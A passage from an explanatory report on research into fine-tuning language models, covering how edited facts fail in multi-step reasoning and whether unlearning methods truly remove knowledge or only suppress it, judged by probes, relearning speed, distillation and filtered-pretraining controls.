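| Base model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
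| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning with practice questions (CaKE) | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning with the added loss | 71 | 62 | 63 |

*Percentage of correct answers on the 213 two-step questions.*

The standard scoring is lenient because it accepts an answer if the right name appears anywhere in the output, in response to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter score that also rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, models trained with the added loss scored 45 to 53 percent, fine-tuned models 11 to 21 percent, and base models 30 to 37 percent. About a quarter of the test questions contained a phrase used in training, but accuracy was about the same on the rest.

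Which entity the bridge's state resembled mattered more than whether it pointed towards the right word. When Shi trained the bridge towards the output direction that makes the model say "Japan", keeping everything else fixed, accuracy fell to 22 or 23 percent, below ordinary fine-tuning. Training towards the word's input embedding gave 25 to 27 percent. Across 18 variants in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of the reading window where the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one.

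The added loss also reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about other subjects of the same relation that it had got right before, compared with 42 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 98 percent with AlphaEdit.

### Practice questions and circuit-wide editing

Many researchers instead think the model fails because it has not practised reasoning with the new fact. CaKE, a 2025 method, trains the model on practice questions that another language model writes for each new fact. In Shi's test, this did no better than fine-tuning on rewordings. CaKE does score higher on MQuAKE's usual mixture of questions, but many of those ask for the new fact itself as the final answer, and ordinary fine-tuning already got 81 to 89 percent of that kind right.

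Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, argue that an edit has to change both where the network stores a fact and the route the fact takes through the network. Their method, MCircKE, builds a multi-step question from facts the model knew before the edit. It uses gradients to find the 4,000 to 10,000 connections that matter most for answering the question, then trains low-rank updates only on the components they connect. The table compares MCircKE with other methods on MQuAKE. ROME often teaches the model the single fact but rarely its consequences.

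| Method | GPT-2 Large, single | GPT-2 Large, multi | GPT-2 XL, single | GPT-2 XL, multi | GPT-J, single | GPT-J, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.0 | 15.0 | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| LoRA | 48.9 | 24.1 | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 |
| CaKE | 71.7 | 35.0 | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 |
| MCircKE | 64.9 | 50.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

*Percentage of correct answers to single-step questions and to questions with two to four steps.*

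One probable cause of ROME's low multi-step scores is that its update responds to the key for the edited subject's name, so it may do little when the edited fact is a later step and the question never names its subject. Zhao and colleagues did not separate edits to the first step from edits to later steps, but Shi did for AlphaEdit, which works on a similar principle. AlphaEdit answered 30 to 58 percent of two-step questions when the edit changed the first step, and 6 to 12 percent when it changed only the second. The edited subject is always named in Shi's 213 questions.

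In GPT-2 Large, updating only the circuit gave 68 percent on multi-step questions, compared with 39 percent for the whole network, 26 percent for only the MLPs, and 15 percent for a random set of connections as large as the circuit. The choice of circuit therefore matters, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning favors the method, which uses a multi-step question to decide what to train. A developer who adds a fact usually doesn't know which later questions will depend on it. The method's lead over CaKE also shrank to 3 points in GPT-J, the largest of the three models.

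These results don't show that the later part of the circuit needed changing. MCircKE's edits improved the new bridge entity's typical rank from 1,072 to 34 when the model's final hidden state was read as a word. The method may therefore work partly by putting the right bridge entity into the hidden states, as Shi's loss does. Patching the base model's bridge state into a circuit-edited model would show whether the edits had improved anything else.

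### The same weights with a different objective

Shi compared two versions of fine-tuning that used the same rank, layers and sentences about the new fact, but one added a second loss to the ordinary one. A late link from the name to "Japan" is enough to lower the ordinary loss, which only trains the model to say that word after certain prompts. The added loss also trains the description of Elin Berg's country to produce the state that later layers use to look up the yen. The low-rank update could lower both losses, so limited capacity did not cause the failure under the ordinary loss alone.

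The failure also occurs when fine-tuning adds new facts rather than overwriting old ones. Another benchmark has 18 sets of 20 facts that link fictional people to real places and things, such as the bridge where someone works. Answering its questions requires combining one of these facts with something the model learned before fine-tuning, such as which city the bridge is in. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 percent and Llama-3-8B scored 17 percent, and the added loss raised these scores to 41 and 49 percent. When the question named the real place or thing, the models scored 66 and 67 percent. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt had more success with such inferences, but they ranked 20 candidate answers, which is easier than producing the right one.

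The added loss also helped when Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already stated correctly. On two-step questions whose second step was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57 percent. In another test, Shi taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, people's holiday destinations, and asked which language is spoken there. The added loss raised accuracy from 47 to 82 percent, so a model can also combine a newly taught relation with one it already knew.

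However, the improvement is limited to the trained facts. When Shi applied the loss to 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on the relation's other facts barely changed, from 54 to 56 percent. A linear map that turned bridge states into the matching entity states for half of a set of authors did not help with the other half. The loss connects each trained fact to relations the model already has, but there is no sign that it teaches the model to connect new facts without further training.

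## Whether fine-tuning can remove what a network has learned

Developers also use fine-tuning to remove knowledge from a model, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or information that could help someone cause harm. This is called unlearning. Some methods raise the model's error on the unwanted text (gradient ascent), some train the model to refuse, and some push the hidden states for that text towards a random direction. Most also train on other text that covers what the model should still know.

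Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it no longer says where Elin Berg lives. The model may still hold the link between Berg and her home, with fine-tuning having only suppressed its expression. The link may have become weaker, leaving less information about her home in the hidden states. Or the model may now match one that never read about her. Only this last outcome is removal in the strict sense, and testing for it requires a control model trained in the same way on data that leaves her out.

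| Outcome | Model's answers | Probe on the hidden states | Relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Old answer gone | As accurate as before unlearning | Much faster than the control |
| Weakened | Old answer gone or rarer | Less accurate, but better than on the control | Somewhat faster than the control |
| Matches the control | Same as the control | Same as on the control | Same as the control |

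### What each test can miss

The easiest way to test whether fine-tuning has removed something a network learned is to check the model's answers. But the old answer can return when the question is reworded, and a model that no longer works at all also fails to give that answer.

A probe can find an answer that the model doesn't hold, because the probe learns the answer during its own training. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned a class of pictures. The classifiers' accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero within a few training steps, while a probe on their hidden states stayed almost as accurate as before. But a probe also did fairly well on a model that had never seen the class. A network that has learned to recognise cats and trucks has features for things like fur and wheels, and a probe trained on labelled pictures of dogs can use those features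 to pick out dogs.

A probe's score means little without a control. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on a ten-class image dataset. In the original classifier, a probe recovered the class to be forgotten 98.2 percent of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB, it recovered the class 46.0 percent of the time, close to the rate for a model retrained without that class. Compared only with the 10 percent expected from guessing, the same result would have looked like a failure.

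A probe that scores below chance can also make a distinction look removed when the network still holds it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small network to hide the direction that a probe reads. A fresh probe then got 18.9 percent of the labels right, but reversing all its answers would make it right 81.1 percent of the time.

The reverse fine-tuning of letter-counting and story models tested relearning speed, the number of training steps needed to restore a lost behaviour, compared with a control. The weakness of such a test is that its training data may contain the missing answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some evaluations give the model so much new information that they reteach it the subject, which can hide successful unlearning. They recommend that evaluations add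 as little information as possible.

Retraining a network on some of the facts it was made to forget, then testing it on the others, can show whether unlearning removed them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 3B after five common unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on 10 or 30 percent of the forgotten facts substantially restored the rest. Unless the facts predict one another, the restored ones must still have been stored in the model's weights after unlearning.

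### A secret that returned after one step

Rupa and Andy planted a sentence containing a secret in the training text of a transformer with about 810,000 weights, and trained it until it completed the sentence with a probability of 1. They used activation patching to trace the behaviour to one of the network's 32 attention heads. Training only that head, which holds 0.76 percent of the weights, cut the probability of the secret to about 1 in 8,000, but a probe could still separate the secret from a control text with 100 percent accuracy. After an edit to the head's value weights, which determine what information the head passes on, a single gradient step on the secret brought its probability back above 0.9.

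The probe and relearning results are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. The network held only one secret, so the probe only had to recognise one string, and Rupa and Andy say that its perfect score was built into the design. In the relearning test, the unedited network is listed as needing two steps even though it had never lost the secret, so a difference of one step means little. There is also no figure for a network that never had the secret. The secret stayed hidden when the training text didn't contain it, with a probability below 0.003 over 50 steps.

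Better evidence comes from a network with nine planted secrets, where the researchers could train the probe on some and test it on another. The editing method MEMIT cut the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still scored 100 percent.

But when the network recites a text, it may not use the signal that the probe detects. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, deleting the probe's direction from the hidden states at one layer removed most of the probe's signal there, but the model still recited memorised passages such as software licences. The probe seems to detect that a text is familiar rather than its content. Secrets planted by fine-tuning may also be a poor stand-in for what a model learns in pretraining. A probe trained on passages that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on a secret planted in the same model.

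### Why unrelated training can bring knowledge back

Unlearned knowledge can return even when later training data doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends less than was commonly thought on whether the new data shares a topic with the forgotten material. Earlier tests had trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. After a model had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, Latin filler text restored about as much as passages about him did.

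Yoon and colleagues propose that when fine-tuning brings back forgotten facts, the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic. They took a Llama-2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, trained it to forget ten of them, and tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same ten authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. When the unlearning method was 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts didn't bring back any names, however long the training lasted, while the name questions brought them back within a few steps. The name questions also worked better after two other unlearning methods. After one of these, SCRUB, they restored the names completely, although SCRUB had done well in the probe test on image classifiers.

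This happens because every answer began in nearly the same way, with words like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning can make the whole answer unlikely by making this opening unlikely, while leaving the link to the name mostly intact. As unlearning continued, the model's error grew faster on the opening words than on the names. Later training on any sentences of the same form restores the opening, and the model then produces the name again.

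To test this account, the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. The two errors then grew at similar rates, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, scoring 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the other authors. However, part of the improvement may have come from the relearning data, which kept the original wording and so was now less like the questions used for unlearning.

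### General damage that looks like removal

A developer can easily make a model lose a fact by damaging the whole model. When Rupa and Andy applied gradient ascent to Pythia-70M, the memorised passages became extremely unlikely under the model, but its perplexity on other text (higher means worse prediction) rose from 191 to about 10,200.

Such damage can look like resistance to relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They used the squared gradient to measure how far unlearning changed each weight's influence on the model's error for the text to be forgotten, for neighbouring text from the same field that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. They then gave 11 of the unlearned models the same small amount of retraining.

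| Models after unlearning | Change on text to forget | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged (3) | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working (5) | 6.1 to 7.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged throughout (3) | 2.8 to 14.2 | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0 to 1.2 |

*Changes are in percent, and accuracy regained is in percentage points.*

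Across the 11 models, those that changed more internally on the text to be forgotten tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65), so a large internal change is not a sign of lasting removal. The correlation is partly due to three models that barely changed, which had forgotten nothing and so had nothing to regain. The models with general damage regained almost nothing because they had stopped working properly on everything else too. The study has no control model that never had the knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was relearning from scratch.

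It is hard to remove only the chosen item without affecting related material. Among the methods that changed Llama-3.1-8B without damaging the whole model, only RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random direction, changed the model's internal processing of the target text more than that of neighbouring text (7.0 against 6.0 percent). It cut accuracy on the target questions by 48 percent and on neighbouring subjects by 28 percent. DPO changed the processing of neighbouring text more than twice as much as that of the target text, yet accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by only 7 percent. Either the internal measure overstates the harm or the questions missed some of it. Shared arrangements, like the rings that edits shattered in the networks of Nishi and colleagues, would make such spillover likely, but Ataee and Triantafillou did not look for them.

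### Training only the weights that seem to hold the knowledge

Localised unlearning tries to limit side effects by updating only some of the weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that these updates should target the MLP layers where a model looks facts up. Disabling only the later components that extract the answer leaves the fact in the hidden states, where the model might still reach it by another route.

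In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (EMNLP 2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on whether updating chosen weights causes better unlearning. They found that the set of weights that has to change is "not strictly determined", which undermines the idea that locating the right weights leads to effective removal. Hase and colleagues, and Wang and Veitch, had found much the same for model editing.

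The number of weights edited may matter more than their exact position. Rupa and Andy trained eight small networks, each with its own secret, then located the heads responsible for the secret and edited only those. The secret became an unlikely output in the four networks where they edited nine or more heads, but remained in the four where they edited five or fewer. Training length also varied between the networks, so the number of heads may not be the cause.

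Localisation methods are hard to judge when nobody knows where a network stores its knowledge, because comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) chooses in advance which weights will store certain facts, then trains the model on those facts, so later methods can be tested against known locations.

### Matching the control's answers

A fine-tuned model can give almost the same outputs as a model that never learned a skill and still differ from it internally. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the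 bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. Models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction behaved similarly.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that models with identical outputs can diverge after a single gradient step on the output layer. For example, suppose two classifiers each compute two feature values for a picture and multiply them by two output weights. Even if they give the same outputs for pictures P and Q, their outputs can differ after each takes one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, to raise its output for Q towards 1.

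| | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Features of Q | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Outputs for P and Q | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Output weights after one step | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, −0.9) |
| Outputs after one step | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.2 |

The unlearned model's output for Q changes twice as much, and its output for P also changes. The two models' outputs stay equal after every such step only if the models have essentially the same features, with the same strengths.

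Dolgova and colleagues tested eight methods for making an image classifier forget a fifth of its training pictures, and compared the results with a model retrained without those pictures. Most methods did well on the usual measures, but none came close to matching the retrained model's features on the forgotten pictures. Apart from the original model and one method that had barely changed it, models with a larger mismatch also differed more from the retrained model after partial relearning. The unlearned models also did worse on a new task, scoring between 75.5 and 89.7 percent when given a new output layer for recognising flowers, compared with 90.3 percent for the retrained model. For one method, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, so their absence was probably a cause of the loss.

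Matching a network retrained without the deleted data can even require a feature that the original network never had. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a small network. In their example, a pattern agrees with the right answer at strength 0.01 in 99 percent of the training examples and contradicts it at strength 0.99 in the other 1 percent. These effects cancel on average, since 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so a network trained on everything ignores the pattern and relies on an easier clue that holds in every example. A network retrained without the 1 percent relies on the pattern instead, and the clue becomes negligible. Unlearning by giving the deleted examples random labels never completes this switch, even with extra training on the remaining data. Gradient ascent does, but it can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

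### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the English-only control, it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. The teacher was the same as in the earlier test, and the student matched it about as closely, but the starting weights were different.

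When a new network is trained to copy a teacher's outputs, nothing in the training pushes it to develop abilities that the teacher has but those outputs don't show. If a network already has the components for such an ability, training can match the outputs by suppressing those components.

In the two-layer network of Springer and colleagues, a feature's strength is the product of two weights, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. A weight that survives unlearning can therefore speed up relearning. If unlearning has set the first weight to 0 and left the second at 1, one step with an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 raises both the first weight and the feature's strength to 0.1. In a fresh network where both weights are 0.01, the same step raises each to 0.011 and the strength to about 0.0001. This example is simplified, and Lee and colleagues did not trace which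 components survived in their models, but a result from Rupa and Andy is consistent with it. They distilled a clean teacher into a network that already held nine secrets. The network stopped reciting the secrets and predicted other text as well as before, but a probe still scored 92 percent, compared with 66 percent at the teacher's most readable layer.

Developers usually don't have a clean teacher like the one in these experiments, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had only been through ordinary unlearning, with three different methods. The fresh students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were close to the control. The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic test, the students of an RMU teacher did worse than those of a better teacher. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems,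 compared with 1.3 percent for the better teacher. It solved only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80 percent.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one partway. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

and then distilled the unlearned model into it. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is an entirely fresh network. Higher values of α gave more resistance to relearning and needed more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, this method matched retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. The results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. Relearning became slower, but the model scored 4.9 percent lower on a general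 knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar compromise. The researchers suspect that they distilled it on too little text, only 0.015 percent of the size of the original pretraining data.

### Models that never saw the data

The usual control for removal is a model pretrained on filtered data, but such a model may not be hard to teach the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless test subject and pretrained models on web text after removing the most medical fifth. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

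The researchers compared four approaches. One filters out whole documents, and another filters out only the medical words within documents. The other two combine document filtering with either RMU after pretraining or suppression during pretraining. Suppression takes one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps.

| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
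| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens needed to catch up, by number of parameters.*

The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and after document filtering it caught up by training on only about 0.0005 percent as much text. It had still learned general English and much biology, and the filter probably missed some medical text. A model can therefore learn a subject quickly even if it never had the missing knowledge, so tests of unlearning have to compare relearning speeds instead of treating fast relearning as proof that the knowledge was only suppressed.

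A model's outputs can be misleading about how much knowledge unlearning has removed. Before any medical fine-tuning, the largest model treated with the unlearning method RMU did worse on medical questions than the one with suppression during pretraining, but it needed only about a fourteenth as much text to catch up.

The models with suppression during pretraining were also slower to learn medicine than models trained with document filtering alone, by a factor of 20 at the largest size. A model can't know less about medicine than one that never learned it, so the extra delay must come from something that interferes with learning. Suppression did little harm to performance on general text, though the largest model did slightly worse on biology questions than the one with document filtering alone. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over word filtering had disappeared by the end of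 the longest fine-tuning runs, which used about 0.08 percent as many tokens as pretraining.
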